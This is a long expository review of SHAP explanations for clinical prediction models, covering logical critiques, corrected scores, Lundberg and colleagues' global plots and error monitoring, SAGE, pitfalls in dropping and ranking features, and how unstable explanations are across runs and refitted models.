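Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticise SHAP on logical grounds in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They look for sufficient sets of features, which guarantee the prediction when fixed at the patient's values, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and otherwise irrelevant.

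Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give a small example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model has two yes-or-no features, here called A and B, and their four combinations are equally common.

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 1 | 1 |
| A absent | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For a patient with both features, the model outputs 1. Knowing that A is present guarantees this output, so A alone is the only minimal sufficient set, and B is irrelevant. The SHAP values suggest the reverse:

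| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B first | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.50 |
| average | 0 | +0.25 |

A's two contributions cancel. B gets credit because it greatly changes the prediction for patients without A, although it does not change the prediction for this patient. Because the features are independent, conditional and marginal values give the same result.

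*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features. Létoffé and colleagues show that the problem does not depend on outputs that jump abruptly between a few values. In their continuous model, whose rate of change is limited, the relevant feature still gets 0 and the irrelevant one 0.5. With continuous outputs, they must also choose a tolerance, the smallest change that counts as a different prediction.

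BMI in the U-shaped model is a more ordinary example of a relevant feature with a SHAP value of 0. Changing a patient's BMI from 30 to 34 moves the log-odds by 0.6, so BMI is relevant at any tolerance below 0.6.

These examples show that SHAP values do not reliably rank features by relevance in this logical sense, but they do not show an error in the division of credit. Patients with B have an average output of 1.25, compared with 0.75 overall, so B helps explain why this patient's output is above average even though it does not help guarantee that output. SHAP values are therefore unsuitable for a clinician who wants to know which findings guarantee the prediction.

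### Corrected scores

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the value function, not Shapley's formula. Their 2026 paper uses a replacement that sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, A then gets a score of 1 and B gets 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

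The correction has drawbacks. The new scores add up to 1 instead of to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They are never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. In an additive risk model with a small tolerance, every feature may be needed to guarantee the prediction, and then all features get the same score. The corrected scores are better suited to yes-or-no classifications than to finely graded risks.

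Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, because checking every possible input takes too long. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement on the top five features was 0.69 to 0.84 for single decision trees, but only 0.05 to 0.43 for boosted trees. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal for boosted trees, which clinical researchers often explain with SHAP, although the comparison cannot show which ranking serves those researchers better.

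### Which models an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask whether a reader learns anything from SHAP values beyond the prediction. Suppose the reader knows only that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. Many trees would give a particular patient the same prediction as the model, and some of those would also give the same SHAP values. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples of other patients, the trees that match both the prediction and the SHAP values cannot produce every pattern of predictions that is possible when only the prediction has to match. This is a minimal requirement, since ruling out a single pattern may be enough to meet it.

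Marginal SHAP values fail even this test for trees of unlimited depth. They depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for records that share at least one exact value with the patient being explained. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite number of other patients in tiny leaves and give them any predictions without changing the SHAP values. Explaining any finite number of additional patients does not help.

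The result also holds for additive models whose components are trees of unlimited depth. This is consistent with the exact formula for additive models because the formula describes only one point on each feature's curve. If the curve can jump anywhere, its height at a BMI of 30.0 does not restrict its height at 30.1.

When tree depth is limited, the SHAP values do rule some patterns out. A tree with at most K levels has at most 2<sup>K</sup> different outputs, so it cannot fit arbitrary predictions for a large number of patients. Clinical models have a limited number of trees of limited depth, so the unlimited case is too pessimistic for them. The proof for the unlimited case also assumes continuous features with no exact ties between patients, whereas many patients in medical records share values such as sex or a diagnosis. But the positive result establishes only that a reader can learn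 something from the explanation, and Günther and colleagues leave open how much.

### What a reader can rely on

Some conclusions from SHAP values hold however complex the model is. The base value and the SHAP values always add up to the prediction. If the SHAP values are marginal, a nonzero value means the model uses that feature somewhere. A feature the model uses can still have a SHAP value of zero, as the BMI example shows.

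A SHAP value can show how changing a feature would affect the prediction only if the model is at least roughly additive around the patient. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show why in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, using a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients with records similar to one patient's, the SHAP value for age was higher in those who were older, but raising that patient's age lowered the predicted risk. This can happen because changing age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the prediction depends on all of them together.

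They prove that a model is close to additive in a region if each feature's SHAP value there depends almost entirely on that feature's own value. If the unexplained variance is at most ε for each of d features, some additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With ten features and an unexplained variance of 0.01 for each, the mean squared error could be as high as 1. In a model that outputs log-odds, a typical error could then multiply or divide the odds by 2.7.

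Their proposed explanation card therefore includes a check. It takes the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, varies a feature such as age in each record, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction beside the SHAP values. If these two changes are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP values to judge the effect of age. This check runs the model on altered records, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A doctor who only wants to know how the prediction responds to age could look at those results and skip the SHAP values.

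## From single patients to the whole model

The explanation card compares one patient's SHAP values with those of 50 similar patients. Lundberg and colleagues work on a larger scale, explaining every prediction that a model makes for a whole dataset and then averaging, plotting or clustering the explanations. Together, the local explanations should show how the model behaves overall without hiding the differences between patients.

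### The three datasets

They demonstrate their tools on three boosted tree models.

| | Mortality | Kidney disease | Procedure duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | a US health survey of 1971–74, with follow-up to 1992 | a study of chronic kidney disease at seven centres | records of two hospitals, 2012–16 |
| Size | 14,407 people, of whom 4,785 died | 3,939 patients, 10,745 visits | 147,000 procedures |
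| Features | 79 | 333 | 2,185 |
| Prediction | risk of death over 20 years | end-stage kidney disease within four years of a visit | time the patient spends in the room |
| Model | 6,765 trees, up to 4 forks deep | 2,300 trees, up to 5 forks deep | 530 trees, up to 10 forks deep |

The mortality model predicts the hazard, which is the rate of death at a given moment among people still alive. Its SHAP values are contributions to the logarithm of the hazard, so a value of +0.6 multiplies the hazard by about 1.8. The kidney model's output is in log-odds. Many features of the duration model record only whether a particular word appears in the notes written before surgery.

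### Trees against linear models and neural networks

Lundberg and colleagues claim that trees can predict better than a neural network and can also be easier to interpret than a linear model. They split each dataset at random into training and test parts 100 times and refitted the models each time. The tree models beat a linear model on all three datasets (P < 0.01). They also beat a neural network on procedure duration (P < 0.01) and mortality (P = 0.03). On kidney disease, the difference between the tree model and the neural network missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (P = 0.08), although Lundberg and colleagues describe the tree models as better on all three datasets.

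The neural networks were not an especially strong comparison. Training one on the mortality data took hours, so the researchers tuned it by hand and settled on a single hidden layer of 20 units. They also split the kidney data by visit. If one patient's visits fell in both the training and test sets, the test was easier than predicting the outcome of a new patient.

The claim about interpretability rests on a simulation. The researchers kept the real features of the mortality dataset but replaced the outcome with an artificial risk that depended only on age and BMI. The effect of age was always linear, while the effect of BMI changed from linear to U-shaped in 11 steps. The linear model was more accurate at first, but the trees overtook it as the curve became stronger. The linear model also began to give weight to irrelevant features because some of them helped it approximate the curve, while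 the trees used only age and BMI throughout.

This shows that a linear model with the wrong form can mislead readers about which features matter. It is weaker evidence against regression as statisticians practise it, because adding the square of BMI would have given the regression the same form that generated the risk. The simulation also favoured the trees by using the exact risks as outcomes. Real patients either die or survive, and the randomness in those outcomes makes it easy for a flexible model to fit irrelevant features.

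### The average size of a feature's SHAP values

The simplest way to summarise a model is to take each feature's SHAP values for all n patients, ignore their signs and average them:

importance of feature i = ( |φ<sub>i</sub>(patient 1)| + … + |φ<sub>i</sub>(patient n)| ) / n

Averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values across patients prevents positive and negative values from largely cancelling out. Clinical papers usually rank features with a bar chart of these averages.

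Lundberg and colleagues prefer the mean absolute SHAP value to gain, the ranking built into most tree software. Gain adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the training error. In the toy tree that scores fever and cough together at 80, predicting the average of 20 for everybody gives a mean squared error of 1,200. The split on fever reduces this to 800, and the split on cough removes the rest, so fever has a gain of 400 and cough 800. In the revised tree, a cough always adds another 10 points and the first split is on cough. The error starts at 1,425, and the first split again reduces it to 800. Cough's gain therefore falls from 800 to 625 even though cough matters more, while its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 20 to 25.

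The paper overstates the case when it says that the averages keep the theoretical guarantees of SHAP values. The averages do not add up to any prediction. Consistency applies to signed values, so a SHAP value may rise from −3 to −1, as the property requires, while its absolute value falls. Clinical authors sometimes use the term even more loosely. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* calls SHAP "globally consistent", meaning that explanations can be consistently aggregated across predictions. The consistency property compares two models' explanations of the same case and does not cover combining explanations across patients.

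### Summary plots

An average also mixes the size of an effect with how common it is. Suppose a rare blood abnormality adds 2 to the log-hazard of one person in a hundred. Its SHAP value is +1.98 for them and −0.02 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is about 0.04. A feature that raises the log-hazard of half the population by 0.04 and lowers that of the other half by 0.04 has the same average. Yet the abnormality multiplies the hazard by about seven in people who have it, while the common feature makes the hazards of the two halves differ by only 8%.

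A SHAP summary plot distinguishes features that have small effects on many patients from those that have large effects on a few. Each feature has a row, with one dot per patient. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values. In the mortality plot, age has the largest effects, followed by sex. Men are about 0.6 higher in log-hazard than women, equivalent to about seven years of age. Blood protein has a small average effect, but high levels greatly raise the predicted risk of a few people, who appear as a long tail of dots to the right.

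Many laboratory measurements have such tails, which always extend towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that there are many more ways to die abnormally early than to live abnormally long. This fits what doctors know about extreme test results. But each tail is based on few people, and a model can easily fit chance patterns in a small group. A developer should therefore count the patients and deaths behind a tail before treating it as a finding.

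### Dependence plots

A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail. Each patient is a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the model were additive and the SHAP values marginal, all the dots would lie on a single curve. Vertical spread means that the feature's SHAP value also depends on other features.

In the mortality model, the SHAP value for systolic blood pressure starts to rise between 120 and 140 mmHg. At 180 mmHg the values range from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the same reading multiplies one person's predicted hazard by 1.2 and another's by 1.8. Age, shown by the colour of each dot, explains most of this spread, because high blood pressure adds more to the predicted risk of younger people. A partial dependence plot, an older tool showing the model's average output at each value of a feature, hides this difference because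 it gives only one curve. The kidney model has a similar bend at about 125 mmHg, and its spread seems to come partly from blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

### SHAP interaction values

Colour can suggest which feature causes the spread, but it cannot measure that feature's share. SHAP interaction values do this by giving credit to pairs of features. For features i and j,

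Φ<sub>i,j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ s! (M − s − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S, i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S) ]

where S runs over the sets that contain neither i nor j, and s is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the effect of adding both features beyond the sum of their separate effects. The 2 in the denominator splits the joint effect equally, half to Φ<sub>i,j</sub> and half to Φ<sub>j,i</sub>. What remains of a feature's SHAP value is its main effect:

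Φ<sub>i,i</sub> = φ<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> Φ<sub>i,j</sub>

The earlier sickness score was 5 for fever or cough alone and 2 for both. The only possible S is the empty set, so the bracket is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. This is split equally between the two symptoms, so each has an interaction value of −4. Each SHAP value was +1, which leaves a main effect of 1 − (−4) = +5. The two interaction values add up to the −8 interaction, which could not be seen from the SHAP values alone.

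The results are harder to interpret when three features act together. Suppose a score is 1 if a patient has all three of certain symptoms and 0 otherwise, with a base value of 0. For a patient with all three, each symptom has a SHAP value of 1/3. The formula gives each symptom an interaction value of 1/4 with each of the other two, so its main effect is 1/3 − 2/4 = −1/6. The main effect is negative even though no symptom lowers the score. Trees four or five forks deep can contain such combinations, so a main effect does not always show what a feature does on its own.

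The output is also large, since 333 features give each kidney patient 55,278 different pairs of features. Tree SHAP makes the calculation feasible by explaining each prediction once with a feature fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent, but someone still has to choose which pairs to plot.

Lundberg and colleagues plot three interactions. The first plot divides the credit for blood pressure into a part due to its interaction with age and a remainder, and confirms that age causes most of the spread in that credit. The second shows that men have a higher predicted mortality than women at every age, and that the difference is largest at 60. The third, from the kidney model, shows that a high white blood cell count raises the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen is also high.

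### Monitoring a model's errors

Once the outcome is known, SHAP can also divide a model's error on one case among its features. The value function is then the loss, for example the squared difference between the predicted and actual duration of a procedure. If a procedure took 120 minutes and knowing the room moves the prediction from 90 to 110, the squared error falls from 900 to 100. SHAP attributes this reduction to the room as a negative value. A feature with positive values makes the predictions worse.

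To simulate a model in use, Lundberg and colleagues trained the duration model on one year of procedures and ran it on the next three. Two thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap did not noticeably change the model's overall error, because the two rooms handled a small fraction of all procedures. But in a plot of the loss credited to the room 6 feature, the values changed from negative to positive at the swap. Counting how often each label occurs would not have caught the error if the hospital used the two rooms equally often.

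The same plots revealed two problems that nobody had introduced on purpose. In one, the error attributed to general anaesthesia rose sharply for a short time early in the simulated deployment. The researchers checked the hospital's records system and found a broken link between the anaesthetist's note and the anaesthesia-type field, which had left the field blank for some procedures.

The other problem developed gradually. One feature recorded whether a patient was having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a procedure in which doctors burn or freeze heart tissue to treat an irregular heartbeat. The feature reduced the model's error at first but increased it by the end of the three years (P = 5.4 × 10<sup>−19</sup> for the change). Data from the heart laboratory showed that these procedures had become much shorter in 2014, but the model was still predicting the old durations. The procedures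 took less time because the hospital had begun to use a faster freezing catheter, its burning catheters had improved, and specialised technicians had shortened the preparation.

These are the best-supported findings in the paper, because the researchers traced each one to a known cause outside the model. The method requires known outcomes. A hospital learns how long a procedure took on the same day, but it would have to wait up to four years to calculate the error of a kidney failure prediction. Someone must also decide when a change deserves attention. If a hospital tested all 2,185 features for drift at the 5% level, about 109 would raise a false alarm by chance.

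### Grouping patients by their explanations

Lundberg and colleagues cluster patients by their SHAP values rather than by their measurements. Clustering by measurements offers no natural way to compare a year of age with a unit of cholesterol, and it does not account for which measurements matter for the outcome. SHAP values all have the units of the model's output, and they are small for features that hardly affect the prediction. Patients in the same cluster therefore tend to have similar predictions for similar reasons.

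In the mortality data, the clusters included people with high blood pressure at a young age, young people with signs of inflammation, and underweight older people. For kidney disease, the researchers looked for the main directions in which the explanations varied. One direction followed creatinine in the blood, and the other followed the ratio of protein to creatinine in the urine. Some patients were at high risk mainly because of their blood creatinine, and others mainly because of the urine ratio. The researchers take this as confirmation that doctors should measure both.

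Patients with similar SHAP values can have different conditions. In the U-shaped BMI model described earlier, patients with a BMI of 18 and of 34 both have a SHAP value of +0.6 for BMI, so clustering could group them together although they need opposite advice. The kidney analysis also partly repeats the ranking of features, because features with large and variable SHAP values dominate the main directions almost by construction.

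### Support from outside the models

Apart from the monitoring results, the findings rest on agreement with earlier medical research. Lundberg and colleagues note that the bend in the blood pressure curve matches a known threshold, the mortality clusters match known high-risk groups, and the two kidney measurements are the established predictors of kidney failure. This agreement is reassuring about the models, but it is weak evidence that the tools can discover anything new, since readers are more likely to notice and report patterns that look familiar.

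The less familiar patterns have less support. The researchers call it plausible that heart disease explains the large sex difference at 60, and they say the white cell result supports the idea that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function. They did not test either explanation in their data. They also cite SPRINT, a trial that randomly assigned patients to a blood pressure target below 120 or below 140 mmHg. The lower target reduced cardiovascular disease but did not affect the progression of kidney disease, so the bend in the kidney model's curve is not a treatment threshold.

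In *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020), a news article from the Allen School, the university's computer science department, Lundberg said the approach could yield "more actionable insights" and, he hoped, better outcomes for patients.

### Influence and accuracy

A feature can change a model's predictions a lot without making them more accurate. Suppose an overfitted model that predicts procedure length adds 10 minutes when the record number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd. The record number then has a mean absolute SHAP value of 10 minutes, although it only adds error.

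Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose a measure of importance called SAGE that detects this. They define the value of a set of features as the accuracy that the model gains from it:

v(S) = E[ loss of the average prediction ] − E[ loss of the prediction from S ]

The SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game, so they add up to the model's total improvement over predicting the average for everyone. The record number increases the mean squared error by 10² = 100, so its SAGE value is −100. Each feature's SAGE value is also the average of its loss-based SHAP values used for monitoring, with the sign reversed so that helpful features are positive.

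Two of the paper's three authors had introduced SHAP, so it amounts to a concession. It states that earlier work had applied SHAP to global importance "only" heuristically, and its comparison of methods marks mean absolute SHAP as unrelated to performance. Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and checked whether a subset's total importance predicted the retrained model's accuracy. SAGE was best or nearly best on all five datasets, but a simple permutation test, which shuffles one feature and records the loss of accuracy, came very close. On bank marketing data, the correlations were 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for the permutation test. The experiments did not include mean absolute SHAP, so they do not show how much worse it would have done.

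Averaging SHAP values of the loss over a dataset also needed 100 to 10,000 times as many runs of the model as SAGE to reach the same result. But SAGE still has the problem of how to handle absent features. Its definition uses the conditional expectation, while the program samples from the marginal distribution.

Mean absolute SHAP is still the right measure for finding which inputs change the score. A developer can learn more by computing both mean absolute SHAP and SAGE values on patients the model was not trained on. If a feature has a large mean absolute SHAP value but a SAGE value near or below zero, the model has probably overfit to it. *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of the textbook mlr3book, recommends independent test data for measures based on performance and describes the choice of data as less important for Shapley values.

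Overfitting can distort SHAP rankings too. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, reports that SHAP values in random forests, like older importance scores, favour high-entropy features, roughly those with many different values. A tree can split a continuous laboratory result at many more thresholds than a yes-or-no diagnosis, so it has more chances to fit noise. Loecher proposes a sample-splitting correction that also shows which features the forest has overfitted.

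### Dropping features with small averages

Researchers often shorten a model by removing the features with the smallest bars in the chart. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this can remove a feature the model depends on, even when that feature's average is exactly zero. In their example, the data lie on a ring, and the model's output clearly depends on a feature whose marginal SHAP value is 0 at every point.

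In a smaller example, every patient in a dataset has an abnormal result on exactly one of two blood tests, A and B.

| Test A | Test B | Share of patients | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | normal | 25% | 1 |
| low | normal | 25% | −1 |
| normal | abnormal | 50% | 0 |
| high | abnormal | none | −3 |
| low | abnormal | none | 3 |
| normal | normal | none | 0 |

The base value is 0. Take a patient with a high A. If A comes first, half of the filled-in values for B are normal and half abnormal, so the average output is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, and A gets −1. If B comes first, the average output stays at 0, and A then raises it to 1, so A gets +1. The average of −1 and +1 is 0, so A's SHAP value is 0 and B's is 1. By symmetry, A also gets 0 for patients with a low A. It gets 0 for everyone else because adding A doesn't change the average output in either order. A's mean absolute SHAP value is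 therefore 0, while B's is 0.5. Yet A alone determines the output for every real patient, so the developer could safely drop test B.

The outputs for impossible patients hide the effect of A. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values, so that the average includes impossible combinations. This raises A's average in the example to 0.5. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that if a feature's average over the shuffled data is at most ε, some model without that feature has a mean squared difference from the original of less than d²ε on the shuffled data. A similar result holds for Kernel SHAP, no matter how poorly it approximates the true SHAP values.

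The guarantee is weak for large models. With 79 features, an average of 0.0001 allows a squared difference from the original model of up to 0.62, while a model that always predicts 0.5 can never exceed 0.25. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their method to researchers who already use SHAP to select features, but do not recommend it as a first choice for that task.

The counterexamples rely on outputs chosen to cancel, so they show that the practice has no general guarantee, but not that it usually fails. Lundberg and colleagues had some evidence for the practice. In 1,000 simulated datasets with 200 features each, ranking features by SHAP recovered more of the truly relevant ones than ranking by gain or permutation, both for single trees and for sums of ten trees. But the features were independent, and the simulation included strong three-way interactions, which permutation handles badly.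 A developer who wants to drop a feature from a clinical model can retrain the model without it and compare the two models' accuracy on new patients.

### Credit shared between correlated features

Correlation causes the opposite error, making a feature look important when the model could do without it. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) illustrate this in *MinShap* with a chain of three measurements. The second is the first plus random noise, the third is the second plus noise, and the outcome is the third plus noise. The first two measurements add no information about the outcome once the third is known.

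*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three measures that give different answers here. Marginal importance is the accuracy that a feature provides alone, conditional importance is what it adds after all the others, and Shapley importance is the average over all orders. If every source of variation in the chain has a variance of 1, the measures explain these amounts of the outcome's variance:

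| Measurement | Marginal | Shapley | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| second | 2 | 0.83 | 0 |
| third | 3 | 1.83 | 1 |

The Shapley column adds up to 3, the total variance that the measurements can explain, but more than a third of this goes to two redundant measurements. Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over orders with the minimum. The first two measurements then score 0 and the third scores 1, so only the third remains. In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 records, their method selected the relevant features more accurately than three established methods.

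The minimum can be 0 even for a feature that helps predict the outcome. Suppose a disease occurs in people who carry exactly one of two mutations, and each person has an independent 50% chance of carrying each mutation. Neither mutation alone gives any information about the disease, so both have a minimum of 0, although together they predict it perfectly. The method's assumptions exclude such cases. The method also missed more of the relevant features when there were few records or many relevant features, and it has to fit new models for many combinations of features.

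These calculations concern predictive power. A bar chart of marginal SHAP values for a fixed model instead credits correlated features according to how the model uses them. If the trees split sometimes on creatinine and sometimes on creatinine clearance, another measure of kidney function, each may rank below a less informative feature that has no substitute. Adding the two SHAP values for each patient before taking the absolute value gives a rough combined importance for kidney function. Treating the two measurements as a single player in the Shapley game is more exact but requires a new calculation.

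### Averages that hide subgroups

A feature may strongly affect a model's predictions for one group of patients and barely affect them for others. Suppose a measurement has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5 among the 5% of patients with diabetes and 0.01 among the rest. Its overall average is about 0.03, so it ranks below a feature with an absolute SHAP value of 0.04 for every patient. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) warns that relying on averages may be especially harmful when people use explanations to check a model's fairness. Its case studies, one of which uses the same health survey as the mortality model, supplement the mean absolute value with other summary statistics.

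The tools of Lundberg and colleagues partly address this objection. A summary plot would show the diabetic patients as a tail of dots but would not identify them as diabetic. Separate bar charts for people with and without diabetes would make the difference obvious, but someone would first have to think of dividing the patients that way. Clustering the explanations can suggest groups that nobody listed in advance. However, a group that makes up 1% of a dataset the size of the mortality survey has only about 144 members.

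## How stable SHAP explanations are

The rankings, plots and clusters described so far each come from one run of the SHAP software on one fitted model. If someone repeats the work, the same patient can get different SHAP values, partly because of the SHAP calculation and partly because of the model.

| What varies | What stays the same | Can the patient's prediction change? | Does Tree SHAP remove the variation? |
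|---|---|---|---|
| the feature sets that the estimator samples | model and background data | no | yes |
| the background data | model | no | yes in the path-dependent form; otherwise only if the whole training set serves as background |
| the training sample | fitting method | yes | no |
| the random seed used in training | fitting method and training sample | yes, unless the fitting involves no randomness | no |
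| the choice among equally accurate models | overall accuracy | yes | no |

### Repeating the explanation of a fixed model

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on unchanged models and found that the features ranked most important often changed. They call this explanation multiplicity, meaning that the same procedure can produce several valid explanations for one case. They used four public datasets, two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes in 392 women. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They explained every test case five times with Kernel SHAP, drawing 100 new background records each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

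With the FT-Transformer, the three features with the largest SHAP values differed between runs in 24 to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. On the larger credit dataset, even the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons, compared with 4% on the smaller one and 6% on the diabetes data. The SHAP values changed little, but a small change can reorder features whose values are close. If two features have values of 0.050 and 0.048, a shift of 0.003 in one can reverse their order. The results are consistent with such small shifts causing the changes in ranking, although Hwang and colleagues did not measure how close the values of neighbouring features were within individual explanations.

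In the worst case they describe, the model gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over the five runs, the applicant's savings ranked from first to fourth and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is unusual, because the median applicant in that dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four runs. Confident predictions generally had steadier explanations than uncertain ones, though several kinds of model showed the reverse on the larger credit dataset.

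Kernel SHAP samples both background records and feature sets, so these figures mix two kinds of noise. Some runs removed the first kind by using the whole training set as background. In those runs, the top three features practically never changed on the diabetes data, which has eight features and therefore only 256 feature sets, all of which Kernel SHAP can cover. The smaller credit dataset has 16 features and 65,536 sets, of which the program used at most 1,024. There, the top three still changed in about 9 to 13% of comparisons for neural networks, which suggests that sampling feature sets caused the changes.

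Sampling is harder with more features. On 420 heart-rhythm records with 278 features, the top three features differed between runs in about 80% of comparisons, and the top feature differed in more than a third. The software kept only ten features per explanation, and in most of the disagreements a feature from one run's top three was missing from the other run's ten.

Hwang and colleagues also kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the models from five different seeds. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, but on the two large ones it changed them less. This makes sense because more training data makes refitted models more alike but doesn't reduce the noise from a background of 100 records.

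### How much background data is enough

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, varied only the background data used to explain a neural network that predicts death, using data from 44,918 hospital admissions involving intensive care. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random samples and used each sample to explain predictions for 13,476 admissions. They divided each importance ranking into quarters and measured how much two rankings overlapped in each quarter, as the number of features in that quarter of both rankings divided by the number in that quarter of at least one.

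| Background patients | Variance of the SHAP values for age (summed over admissions) | Overlap, top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 22 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the background, as sampling theory predicts. Features in the middle of the ranking were the least stable. The exact order of features was much less reliable than which quarter of the ranking each one fell in. On a scale where 1 means identical order, agreement rose only from 0.43 with 100 background patients to 0.64 with 1,000. It is therefore safer to say that lactate is among the most important features than to say that it ranks third.

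SHAP values depend on which patients the background contains. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) concerns the mix of patients with and without the outcome. About 9% of the admissions in Yuan and colleagues' data ended in death. A background with equal numbers of deaths and survivors would raise the base value, so most patients would look low-risk by comparison. More data would not remove this effect, because each patient would still be compared with a different group.

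Some methods make SHAP results more consistent between runs without making them accurate. K-means clustering, which replaces the training records with a small number of typical ones, greatly reduced the variation between runs in tests by Hwang and colleagues. But for a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three features found with k-means differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for plain random sampling.

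### Refitting clinical models

In *Bootstrapping-based regularisation for reducing individual prediction instability in clinical risk prediction models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) drew 200 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the same patients, with repeats allowed) from each of three clinical datasets and trained a small neural network on each sample. They compared an ordinary network with one they designed, which adds a training penalty for predictions that differ from those of the 200 networks.

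| | GUSTO-I | Framingham | SUPPORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40,830 with a heart attack | 4,434 in a study of heart disease | 9,103 seriously ill in hospital |
| Average gap between the ordinary network's prediction and the median refit | 5.9 points | 8.8 points | 9.2 points |
| The same gap for the stabilised network | 1.9 points | 5.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Correlation between the two networks' SHAP values | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

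The two networks separated patients about equally well on each dataset, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the differences. (The abstract gives slightly higher correlations for the first two datasets, 0.89 and 0.97.)

Matijevic and Yau also computed SHAP values for twenty of the refitted networks. On the Framingham data, which have six features, diastolic and systolic blood pressure ranked as the two most important features in one network and at the bottom in some others. The two pressures are closely related, so a network can rely on one in place of the other. This substitution can't fully explain the differences, because both pressures ranked at the top in one network. Matijevic and Yau didn't separate the effect of refitting from any sampling noise in the SHAP values, and they don't report how often the extreme rankings occurred.

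Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for individual-level prediction instability in machine learning for healthcare*, measured the separate effects of the training sample and the random seed on predictions. They trained each model 100 times and recorded the range containing the middle 95% of one patient's predicted risks. The figures below are for simulated patients with a true risk of 40 to 50%.

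| | Logistic regression | Neural network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| New samples of 500 patients | 26 points | 49 points |
| New samples of 5,000 patients | 8 points | 15 points |
| The same 500 patients, new seeds | 0 points | 14 points |

Miller and Blume say the seed has an effect comparable to that of new data. In this example the seed's effect is less than a third as large, but a range of 14 points is still wide for a patient whose data have not changed. The logistic regression has no such range because its fitting procedure always reaches the same solution from the same data. Neural networks also gave less stable predictions than logistic regression on GUSTO-I.

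Two studies outside medicine compared SHAP rankings across many refits. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared 190 pairs of random seeds. Two refits of a tree ensemble usually shared at least four of their top five features, while two refits of a neural network typically shared two or three. Different kinds of model agreed little better than the refitted neural networks did. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), the leading feature ranked first in 96 of 100 models, but features in the middle of the list changed rank. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the background data.

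### Models that predict almost equally well

Refitting produces only the models that one training procedure tends to reach. In *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021) searched for other models. They fitted a logistic regression to data from 17,000 intensive care patients to predict death within 24 hours from 21 features, then varied its coefficients at random and kept 350 versions whose loss was at most 5% above the minimum. On 3,000 other patients, they computed each feature's importance in every version using SAGE values, which measure a feature's contribution to accuracy. They call the method ShapleyVIC.

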